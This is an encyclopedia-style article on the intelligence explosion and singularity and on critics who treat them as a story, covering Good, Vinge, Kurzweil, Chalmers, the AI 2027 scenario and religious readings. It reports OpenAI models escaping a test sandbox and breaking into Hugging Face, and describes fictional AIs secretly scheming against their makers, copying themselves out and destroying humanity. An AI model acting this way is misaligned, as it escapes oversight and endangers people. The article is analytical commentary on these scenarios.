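# Criticism of the intelligence explosion and the singularity as a story

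## What the intelligence explosion and the singularity are, and where the ideas came from

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway rise in machine intelligence. It would occur if each generation of artificial intelligence (AI) designed a better one, and did so faster than the generation before. The technological singularity is a point at which technological change becomes so fast or so strange that earlier ways of predicting human affairs fail. Many writers use the two terms for the same event because they most often name an intelligence explosion as the cause of a singularity. In most versions, the outcome is superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Mathematicians, computer scientists and novelists have forecast something like this since the mid-twentieth century.

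### Three claims under one word

People often conflate three claims when they use the word "singularity." The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished them in a 2007 essay. The inventor Ray Kurzweil claims that technology, above all computing, advances along a smooth accelerating curve, so a careful observer can use the trend to predict when future advances will arrive. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, claimed that once minds greater than human ones drive events, nobody living before the change can foresee what those minds will do. The British statistician I. J. Good described a process in which a machine that is good enough at designing machines designs a better one, which then designs a better one still. This process is now usually called recursive self-improvement, with AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems.

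Each claim could be true without the others. Computers could double in power every two years for a century while people designed every one of them, and that would be Kurzweil's acceleration without Good's loop. Suppose instead that the first machine in Good's loop takes two years to design its successor, and each later machine takes half as long as the one before. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which never exceeds four, so an unlimited number of generations would fit into four years. Mathematicians call a point where a quantity goes to infinity a singularity. A quantity that doubles at fixed intervals never reaches such a point, however large it grows. No real process would keep halving its design time forever, since experiments take time and factories have to make the chips, and nobody's argument in this debate requires a literal infinity. The example only illustrates how runaway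 growth differs from growth that is merely fast.

Kurzweil's account of the singularity conflicts with Vinge's. Kurzweil extends a trend line to describe the world of 2045, but Vinge held that no one can predict what the world will be like after the singularity.

After studying the rival accounts of the singularity for several years, the computer scientist Amnon Eden concluded in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) that every careful version combines acceleration, a break in history and superintelligence. He noted that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts the acceleration and the superintelligence but denies the break, because on a cosmic scale the next step looks no more important than earlier ones. Eden also found that writers differ on whether the superior minds will be machines, a prospect usually presented as grim, or humans who have merged with their technology, a prospect usually presented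 as very good. He thought much of the confusion came from journalists and critics who mixed up the two.

### From von Neumann to Bostrom

The earliest known use of "singularity" in connection with technological progress is in an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam was a close friend of von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, and recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life would have to take an unfamiliar form. He gave no date for the conversation and put no quotation marks around the phrase, so the wording may be his own. His account of the conversation does not mention thinking machines. Von Neumann's own essay about the future, *Can we survive technology*, published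 in Fortune in 1955, was about technology in general, which he thought had outgrown the space and the political organisation of the planet.

Muehlhauser (2012), in a timeline of the idea, quotes a 1951 lecture in which the computing pioneer Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and, at some stage, to take control. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, was writing about an "explosion" by 1959. Good (1962) worried that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better one to replace it, and proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He thought there should eventually be only one such oracle, under the control of the United Nations.

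Later authors quote a passage from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). A blog post, flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, reproduces a note in which Good says he drafted it in April 1963 from two talks and revised it in May 1964. The passage defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

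Good was mostly hopeful, and he opened his paper by claiming that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. He also thought one would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century, but none did. His condition that the machine be docile has held up better than that prediction, and is an early version of the concern about what many writers on AI now call existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

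Vinge gave the event its present name. In a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he said that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In a short piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, he compared the coming change to the centre of a black hole, where the known laws of physics break down. He later found von Neumann's remark in Ulam's obituary of him, and read it as a prediction that technology would become so advanced that the situation would be unknowable. Vinge expected the same result, but because technology would have made something smarter than humans.

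The full statement came at a NASA symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, announced that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. He saw four ways to get there:

- computers that "wake up";
- large networks that do so together with their users;
- interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman;
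- biological improvement of the human brain.

His confidence rested largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He said that if single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, hardware in 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. In that case his prediction would fail, hardware performance would level off early in the new century, and no machine would ever wake up.

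Vinge reported an objection to his own forecast from the writer Charles Platt, who had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. Platt was taking what forecasters call the outside view, which judges a claim by how similar claims have turned out, whereas the inside view judges it by its own arguments. The outside view depends on which past cases one chooses for comparison, known as the reference class. Vinge's forecast could be grouped with earlier promises about thinking machines, which had turned out badly by 1993, or with extrapolations of computing power, which had turned out rather well. Vinge replied to Platt by committing himself to dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years given in his abstract ended in 2023, but the wider range has not yet passed.

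Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. He argued from long series of data, such as how much computation a fixed sum of money buys, and from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives the book's two famous dates as 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the time when humans and computers essentially merge. This ending is much kinder than Good's or Vinge's, because nobody is left behind against their will.

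By then, the two terms had come to overlap in meaning. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that later authors, including Vinge and Kurzweil, had called Good's "intelligence explosion" the singularity. Yudkowsky and his coauthors wrote for the Singularity Institute, a research group that later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

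The philosopher Nick Bostrom also avoided the word "singularity" in *Superintelligence* (2014), because it had gathered too many meanings. He went back to Good's mechanism and asked what forms a superior intellect might take, how quickly it might arrive and how people could keep control of it. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book for the journal *Futures*, found it much clearer and more rigorous than earlier literature. Bostrom brought the subject to many philosophers and policy researchers who had paid no attention to Kurzweil.

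### The fiction alongside

Stories about superior minds predate the forecasts. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that has destroyed its machinery after a philosopher warned that machines might evolve, become conscious and enslave their makers. J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911) and Olaf Stapledon's *Odd John* (1935) each follow a child whose intellect surpasses that of the adults around him. In Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926), which *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* summarises, a scientist builds a metal brain, and while he is away the brain builds giants to conquer the world.

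John W. Campbell introduced the idea of self-improvement. In his story "The Last Evolution" (1932), thinking machines outlive humanity and design their own successors. In "The Machine" (1935), a mechanical mind that has cared for people too well leaves the Earth so that they will learn to manage for themselves. Campbell later edited the magazine *Astounding*, renamed *Analog*, for more than thirty years. In March 1966 he published "Bookworm, Run!", an early story by Vinge about a chimpanzee with a computer link to its brain.

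Vinge, who later named the singularity, was already publishing fiction about enhanced minds the year after Good's paper. He also taught at San Diego State University, and he won several Hugo Awards, the best-known prize in science fiction. Kurzweil's website, which reprints the 1993 essay as *What is the Singularity?*, introduces Vinge as a professor, computer scientist and novelist. In the *Omni* piece, Vinge presented the singularity partly as a problem for science fiction writers. He wrote that an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. Ten years later he told the NASA audience that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, had perhaps been the first to feel the effect. They had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, he said, but now ran into "an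 opaque wall across the future".

The essay's thirty numbered sources include nine novels or stories, two of them by Vinge himself, in the same alphabetical list as works by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the physicist Roger Penrose. Vinge was still mixing fiction and nonfiction in the outline of his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), which gives suggested reading for each possible path to the singularity. For success in AI research, he offered Good's paper and a satirical future history by the physicist Hannes Alfvén. Good himself, directly after his passage on the explosion, remarked how seldom anyone made the point outside science fiction, and added that "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

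Novelists also took up the forecast, and had to find ways to write about minds that no reader could understand. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* lists some of these methods. In Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters sleep through the singularity and wake to find humanity gone. Other authors described it from the point of view of animals, or of people it had passed by. A character in Ken MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998) makes the joke about "the Rapture for nerds", which critics have repeated ever since. A reviewer for the Los Angeles Review of Books recalled a 2011 talk in which the scholar Neil Easterbrook named the singularity, steampunk and slipstream as three obsessions of science fiction at the time. Films reached a wider audience than the novels, and Eden complained that critics often attack the plot of *The Terminator* when they think they are answering Good or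 Vinge.

### The word in 2026

On 25 July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said on the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed environment during a test of their hacking ability and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI* reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in May that humanity was in the foothills of the singularity, and that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dismissed such talk as invention.

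Reporters disagreed about what Altman had claimed. Quiroz-Gutierrez, writing in *Fortune*, took the singularity to mean AI that surpasses humans. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained it as the point at which AI can improve itself and progress becomes hard to control. Altman's own usage fits neither definition very well. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reported that he sees an exponential curve with no single tipping point. His June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" similarly describes a great change that comes gradually and soon feels routine. This is close to Kurzweil's idea of acceleration, but Altman also writes in the essay that humanity is "past the event horizon", a phrase from Vinge's black hole metaphor.

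The most common reply was that people still direct the research. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, pointed out that the internal settings of models like OpenAI's stop changing after training, so the one that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. A smarter model needs another training run, with new data, thousands of chips and people to start it. They granted that models now write code and produce training data for later systems, but always within a process that humans start. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told *Fortune* that the escaped models were pursuing a task people had given them and that OpenAI was able to shut them down.

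The point about fixed settings is weaker than it seems, because Good's machine designs a successor and doesn't need to alter itself. Human direction matters more. While people choose the questions and judge the results, the loop Good described can be only partly closed, with AI doing a growing share of the work under supervision. Finding out how large that share has become requires measurement rather than a definition.

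Defenders of the forecast treat Good's loop as an argument with premises that anyone can test, and think its association with fiction is irrelevant. Their opponents include critics who treat the singularity as a story and ask where it came from, why it appeals to people and whom it serves, an approach called narrative criticism here. Some of these critics see in it the pattern of a religion, with an end of days and a promise of eternal life. Others object that people who tell the story treat a mere possibility as a prediction, or that AI companies profit from it. Scholars with a rival account expect AI to change the world slowly and unevenly, only as fast as people and organisations adopt it. The two sides disagree about whether the origins of a forecast count against it, whether fiction is what makes people afraid of AI, and what the measurements of 2025 and 2026 show.

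## The case that the intelligence explosion is a reasoned forecast

The most careful version of the defenders' argument comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's idea of machines designing better machines into premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who rejects it has to name the premise that fails. He distinguishes three levels of ability. AI, in his usage, is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his name for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

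1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, it will lead to AI++ within decades.
4. Therefore AI++ will arrive within centuries.

Chalmers attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to every line of his argument. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban on AI research.

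These time limits are very loose. Prinz (2013) replied to the paper that on such a timetable superintelligence may be likely, but nobody now alive should expect to see it. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. A reader could therefore accept the whole argument and still reject every date Vinge or Kurzweil proposed.

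### What each premise needs

Chalmers gives two reasons to think that people can build human-level AI. First, if the brain is a machine, meaning a system whose parts obey natural laws, and if people will one day be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, then the simulation will be an AI. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

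Roger Penrose had denied that an ordinary computer could match the brain, because he held that thinking relies on quantum processes that such a computer can't carry out. Chalmers answers that his argument doesn't require an ordinary computer, and that engineers might build a device that uses the same processes. John Searle and Ned Block had objected that a perfect simulation might still have no mind. For this argument Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, because a system that produced superintelligent results would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. He takes more seriously the possibility that something nonphysical helps to drive human behaviour, though he sees little evidence for it and considers the question open. He also concedes that every route to AI had proved harder than its pioneers promised, and that these failures should make people revise their beliefs.

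The step from AI to AI+ needs what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of building AI that people can easily improve. Machine learning looks extendible, since researchers who have trained one system can usually find a better algorithm or train the next system for longer. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to extend it. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no smarter. This is awkward for Chalmers, who uses brain emulation to show that AI is possible. He replies that emulated brains, running fast or in large groups, would help researchers find an extendible method. An opponent could still hold that nothing can be more intelligent than humans, or that humans can build minds as intelligent as their own but no more so. Chalmers finds neither claim very plausible.

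The step from AI+ to AI++ requires the strongest assumption, which Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis. The thesis is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If this is true and the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its makers, each machine can design a successor at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. After *n* generations, intelligence has grown by a factor of at least 1.1ⁿ, which exceeds 100 by the 49th generation. But Chalmers also describes a case of diminishing returns, in which a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The machines then keep improving forever but never become more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the people who started the process.

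We cannot decide between those two series by logic. Chalmers favours proportionality, partly because small differences between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. He points out that Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. The comparison is suggestive, but it is weak evidence about whether the returns would continue over dozens of generations of machines. Chalmers adds that even a limited rise in intelligence could have some of the effects of an explosion if the machines also became much faster.

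The arithmetic also assumes that intelligence is a single quantity with a meaningful scale. Chalmers admits that for any scale on which his argument works, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He therefore restates the argument so that it doesn't depend on measuring intelligence. This version needs only one ability that amplifies itself, as programming would if better programmers could build still better ones, and a second ability that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, which improves when the first improves enough. Forecasters fifteen years later made much the same assumption about programming.

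### What could stop it

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion into three kinds. Structural obstacles prevent an ability from amplifying itself. Humans might be close to the upper limit of intelligence or unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or returns might diminish, which he considers perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. With a correlation obstacle, programming ability would explode but the abilities that matter to people would not improve. With manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, somebody could create a better system but does not. These include disasters, shortages, laws and lack of interest. The machines might also decline to build successors that were not in their interest, as Good had worried in 1962.

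He thinks manifestation obstacles are the most serious, and that if anything stops an explosion, it will most likely be somebody's motives. But he doubts that governments could hold the technology back indefinitely. When he discussed the question at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the United States would probably not try, for fear that a foreign power would develop it first.

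The phrase "absent defeaters" has irritated some readers. After hearing Chalmers present the argument in a talk, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained in an article on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ and attached the same escape clause to every line. The published paper answers much of this complaint, since it defines all three terms and counts something as a defeater only if it blocks the use of an ability that already exists. The claim is therefore not trivially true.

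Resource limits are harder to classify. Chalmers says in a footnote that the line between lacking an ability and lacking the circumstances to use it is blurry, and gives resource limits as an example. Suppose that AI systems know how to design better successors but have too few chips to test the designs. One could call the shortage a defeater, which leaves the argument intact, or say that the systems never had the ability, in which case a premise is false. No explosion occurs under either description. An argument of this form can show that superintelligence is a serious possibility, which is all that Chalmers claims for it, but a forecast requires an estimate of how many chips there will be.

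### Defenders who warned against stories

Fiction plays no part in these premises, although Chalmers credits Campbell's "The Last Evolution" in a footnote as a forerunner. Other defenders had told readers not to reason from films and novels. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom described a "good-story bias". People hear about the future mostly through entertainment, so they may overestimate the chance of whatever makes a good plot. He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and nothing to replace it. That might be much more probable than human heroes defeating an invasion of robot warriors, but it would be dull to watch. Bostrom suggested correcting for the bias by giving more credence to boring possibilities and less to dramatic ones. He did not think this would necessarily make the future look safer, because some boring possibilities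 involve extinction.

Yudkowsky took the point further in October 2007 in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. More than half the time, he wrote, people responded to the subject of advanced AI by bringing up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They treated these stories as precedents even though they did not believe them to be true. It was as if machines had already started a nuclear war on some other planet and the only question was whether it would happen again here. In another of his examples, somebody mentions connecting a brain to a computer, and the listener pictures the Borg, the cold and cruel half-mechanical villains of *Star Trek*. The Borg are fictional, so the picture contains no information about what such a connection would do to a person.

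Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that a story has to follow a single path. He wrote a mock adventure whose hero carries a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent. Because nobody could read a whole novel like this, a novelist must pick the sword, then pick everything else, and the reader ends up with a long list of guesses that feels like one idea. Yudkowsky explains the problem using bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities still open. The future in *The Matrix* is so specific that it might take 100 bits to single it out, and a person who begins by asking whether that future will come true has skipped about 98 of them.

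Yudkowsky admitted that he had himself treated fiction as evidence. In a discussion of the intelligence explosion, someone argued that Vinge did not expect much from brain-computer interfaces, citing a character in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* who has one but is not very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

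### Why some defenders wrote a story anyway

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027, a detailed month-by-month account of one possible future, written to make a forecast concrete. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027, and Chinese spies steal it the following month. In March OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which can do everything the best human coder does, faster and more cheaply.

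In AI 2027, an AI matches the best humans at all the intellectual work of AI research in August 2027, becomes vastly better than them at it in November, and is much better than humans at every intellectual task by December. AI 2027 estimates each interval by starting with how long the step would take if only humans worked on the software, then shortening it according to an estimate of how much AI would help. It allows for diminishing returns. The 200,000 copies of Agent-3 make algorithmic progress only four times faster, because writing code is one part of research and the other parts hold it up. It also explains that a hundredfold speed-up would not last, since the researchers would soon run into the same limits that human science would have reached years later.

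By September 2027 Agent-4 is secretly working against OpenBrain and plans to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to the company. Staff find suggestive evidence, and somebody leaks their memo to the *New York Times* in October. Company leaders hesitate to stop because the Chinese are two months behind, the same reasoning Chalmers heard at West Point. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which OpenBrain carries on and the machines eventually exterminate humanity, and a "slowdown" ending, in which people regain control.

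AI 2027 is written as a dated narrative for several reasons. Its authors said they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague and wanted to make predictions that others could check years later. Working out the whole picture also made them notice questions they had overlooked. They called the task impossible, but compared it to the war games in which the US military rehearses a conflict over Taiwan. On the Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo said that superintelligence would probably look crazy if it came, and that very few people were thinking about it through concrete stories. He had some grounds for confidence in the method, since a shorter scenario he published in 2021, which ran to 2026, anticipated both restrictions on chip exports and models that reason in written steps.

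Critics called AI 2027 science fiction. Kokotajlo told the writer Jasmine Sun that most fiction tries to entertain or prove a point, whereas he had tried to guess what would actually happen. His group wrote each period in order without aiming at a particular ending, then threw the draft away and started again. It ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. But Kokotajlo also told Sun that the blogger Scott Alexander had rewritten the text several times to make it more entertaining. Alexander didn't change the events, but a livelier telling makes them easier to imagine and remember, which is how Bostrom's good-story bias is supposed to work. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* recommends reading the scenario both as a step-by-step forecast and as speculative fiction steeped in the beliefs of the AI laboratories.

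Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. A median is the date with even odds on either side, so they had thought human-level AI more likely than not to arrive after 2027.

### How the forecast has done so far

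In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo marked their own predictions for 2025. They reported in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Their figures show hits and misses of quite different kinds:

| Prediction for 2025 | In the scenario | In reality |
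|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| When the leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so the authors averaged within each category first. If every prediction counts equally, the mean rises to 75 per cent and the median to 84 per cent. One prediction concerned the length of programming task that an AI can complete 80 per cent of the time, as estimated by the research group METR. The scenario's graph of how this length would grow contained an error. Progress ran at 66 per cent of the pace on the published curve, but 104 per cent of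 the pace on the curve that the authors' model should have produced.

The scenario's forecast of how much AI speeds up AI research, the most important number in its story, scored poorly. One of its authors explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the low score came mostly from a revised estimate of where things had stood in early 2025, and that the more recent figure was the group's best guess. The number was therefore among the hardest to check. By August the group thought that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The update's new forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, the same condition as Chalmers's "absent defeaters".

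Lifland and Kokotajlo also used the marks to revise their dates. At 65 per cent of the original pace, the year in which the scenario goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, they moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The calculation assumes that the later events will happen in the order described, only more slowly, which progress in 2025 cannot confirm. *AI 2027* itself said that its forecast up to the end of 2026 mostly extended existing trends, and that everything after it was much less certain because only then would AI begin to speed up its own development greatly. A reader's comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that there is no score for checking whether a model shares its makers' aims, as there is for benchmark predictions.

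### A takeover story without dates

Yudkowsky had warned against treating fiction as evidence, but he put an invented story at the centre of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the story, a company called Galvanic builds an AI called Sable, which develops aims that nobody intended, copies itself out of the company's computers, acquires money and human helpers, and eventually destroys humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't expect events to go this way. They think the outcome is much easier to predict than the route, just as a beginner who plays a chess champion can be sure of losing without knowing the moves.

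That defence depends entirely on the argument around the story. If superintelligence is coming and will have aims of its own, Sable merely illustrates one way to lose. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, complained that this argument has gaps. In her view, it relies on a sudden leap in ability that gives people no chance to learn from weaker systems first, and the authors hardly defend the idea that such a leap will occur. Readers who have just watched Sable make the leap may not notice. The story also gives no dates, so no one can grade it as Lifland and Kokotajlo graded theirs.

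Writing a scenario forces people to fill gaps of this kind, and sometimes to admit how much depends on their choices. AI 2027 has Agent-3 think in a stream of numbers that humans cannot read. In a note beside the story, it says that the first AIs to automate research might still reason in mostly honest English, and that the story would then be "importantly different and more optimistic". An abstract argument could have left the assumption about how AIs think unstated. Because the scenario states it, researchers can disagree about it and, in time, check whether it came true.

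In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledged a trade-off between detail and plausibility. The group wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be with that much detail. Every event added to a scenario is one more thing that may not happen, so a vivid account of the theft of Agent-2 shows readers how a theft could work but gives them no reason to expect it. The problem grows towards the end of the story, where superhuman machines make the decisions. AI 2027 says there that it is guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans, and likens this to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The group included these guesses because they thought that much of the project's value would be lost without them.

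## The objection that the singularity is a religious story

Stories about superintelligence tend to end with humanity either perishing or entering an age without poverty, disease or death. Many critics recognise these endings from religion, and some make the comparison only to ridicule the forecast. Scholars of religion usually make the more limited claim that writers on AI, knowingly or not, inherited a pattern from Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world.

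### Apocalyptic AI

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci named this pattern "Apocalyptic AI". *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) draws mainly on four popular science books: Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Geraci compares them with ancient texts such as 2 Baruch, 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. In these texts, God is about to defeat evil and found a new kingdom, where the righteous will live forever in purified bodies.

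Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, list four elements of the modern version:

1. The world divides into mind and body, or software and hardware, and only the first of each pair has real value.
2. People suffer because biological minds learn slowly and then die.
3. A glorious new world of computation will end this suffering.
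4. People will enter that world by uploading, which means copying their minds from their brains into machines.

Moravec and Kurzweil also expect future minds to "resurrect" the dead by simulating them in enough detail, and Kurzweil has said he will bring back his father this way. Geraci and Robinson find a parallel between the order of events in these predictions and in Revelation, where Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God replaces the world with a new one. In Moravec and Kurzweil's accounts, technology first creates a paradise on Earth, and then machine minds replace biological life and spread through the universe.

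Geraci claims that the wish to upload historically arose from these apocalyptic traditions. His evidence is mostly the likeness between them, though Kurzweil lends support by calling his own work a "spiritual quest" and writing about the need for a new religion. Geraci admits that nobody could have predicted the wish from a study of ancient Christianity. He also names exceptions, such as the engineer Kevin Warwick, who expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

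Geraci uses Japan to show that a different religious background leads to a different attitude toward robots. When industrial robots first arrived in Japanese factories, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them, and people welcomed the machines without needing a story about an apocalypse. This is reasonable evidence that religion affects how a public receives robots, but much weaker evidence about where Moravec got his forecast. Geraci himself says that the Japanese comparison needs considerably more data.

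Other writers trace the singularity to a different Christian source. Zimmerman, in *The Singularity: A Crucial Phase in Divine Self-Actualization?*, identifies that source as theosis, the doctrine that humans can become God or godlike, and follows it from St Paul through Luther and Hegel to Kurzweil. On that account, the idea of the singularity comes from a belief about human growth, and catastrophe is not essential to it. To settle which account is right, a historian would have to show what Moravec and Kurzweil read and whom they learned from, because a likeness between texts is not enough.

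Geraci makes almost no claim about whether the promises are true. He thinks they matter "whether or not they are plausible", because they influence what people fund and build. A 2007 report from the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress discussed the singularity. Kurzweil's Singularity University, which opened on a NASA site with money from Google, received more than 1,200 applications for the 40 places on its first graduate programme. In Geraci's survey, 30 per cent of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one of the books. But the influence was limited even at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked and where many people told Geraci they had never discussed these ideas.

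### Whether a copy survives

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot did address whether such claims are true, in a 2012 chapter on immortality through software. Kurzweil and Moravec hold that a person is a pattern, so an exact enough copy of the pattern is that person. Proudfoot asked what follows if somebody makes two copies. If each copy is the original person, then by the ordinary logic of identity the two copies are the same person, even though they lead separate lives afterwards. If both are mere copies, then making only one would not have preserved the person either, because a single copy has no better claim to be the original than either of the two.

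The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, in a reply printed with the chapter, agreed that technological resurrection closely follows the religious kind and thought it obvious that religion had inspired it. But he called the puzzle about copies nitpicking. He argued that personal identity is vague in real life, and that an unbroken history makes him the same man he was forty years ago. He thought a simulation that an AI builds decades after his death would lack both that history and his body, while someone whose body parts were gradually replaced with electronics might keep an unbroken history. He and Proudfoot therefore disagree about which kinds of technological survival are possible.

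Proudfoot suggests a psychological reason for the belief. She draws on terror management theory, the view that people protect themselves from the knowledge that they will die by adopting beliefs that promise survival. She adds in a note that this explanation falsifies neither the singularity hypothesis nor religion. Her argument about copies applies only to uploading, and machines could become superintelligent even if no human ever survived inside one.

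### The comparison, feature by feature

Two later writers widened the comparison. Cole-Turner (2012), in *The Singularity and the Rapture*, compared Kurzweil with Hal Lindsey, an American evangelical who wrote in 1970 that Christ would soon lift all true believers into the air, an event evangelicals call the Rapture. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, compared the end times with the fears of people who expect AI to destroy humanity. Superintelligence often corresponds to the Antichrist, who deceives everyone before the final battle. Together the critics have named six main features, each found in some but not all writing on the singularity.

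| Feature | A text that has it | A text that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| A coming break in history | Vinge's 1993 essay, in which the human era ends | Altman's "The Gentle Singularity", in which the change soon feels routine |
| A chosen group that sees it | Kurzweil, who says doubters think in straight lines and miss the exponential curve | Chalmers's paper, which sets out premises that any reader can reject |
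| A higher being | *The Singularity Is Near*, in which the universe itself wakes up | Good's 1962 proposal for an oracle under United Nations control |
| Judgement or ruin | Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which everyone dies | *The Singularity Is Near*, in which humans merge with their machines |
| Release from the body | Moravec's *Mind Children* | Good's argument about machines that design machines |
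| A date within the believer's lifetime | Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 | Chalmers's argument, which allows centuries |

Kurzweil's account has every feature of the pattern except ruin, which explains why critics quote him so often. Yudkowsky and Soares's account includes the break, the higher intelligence and the ruin, but no date or escape from the body. Thelot's version of the pattern runs from a fallen world through tribulation to utopia, combining the paradise that optimists promise with the disaster that pessimists fear. Few of the people Thelot describes believe in the whole sequence.

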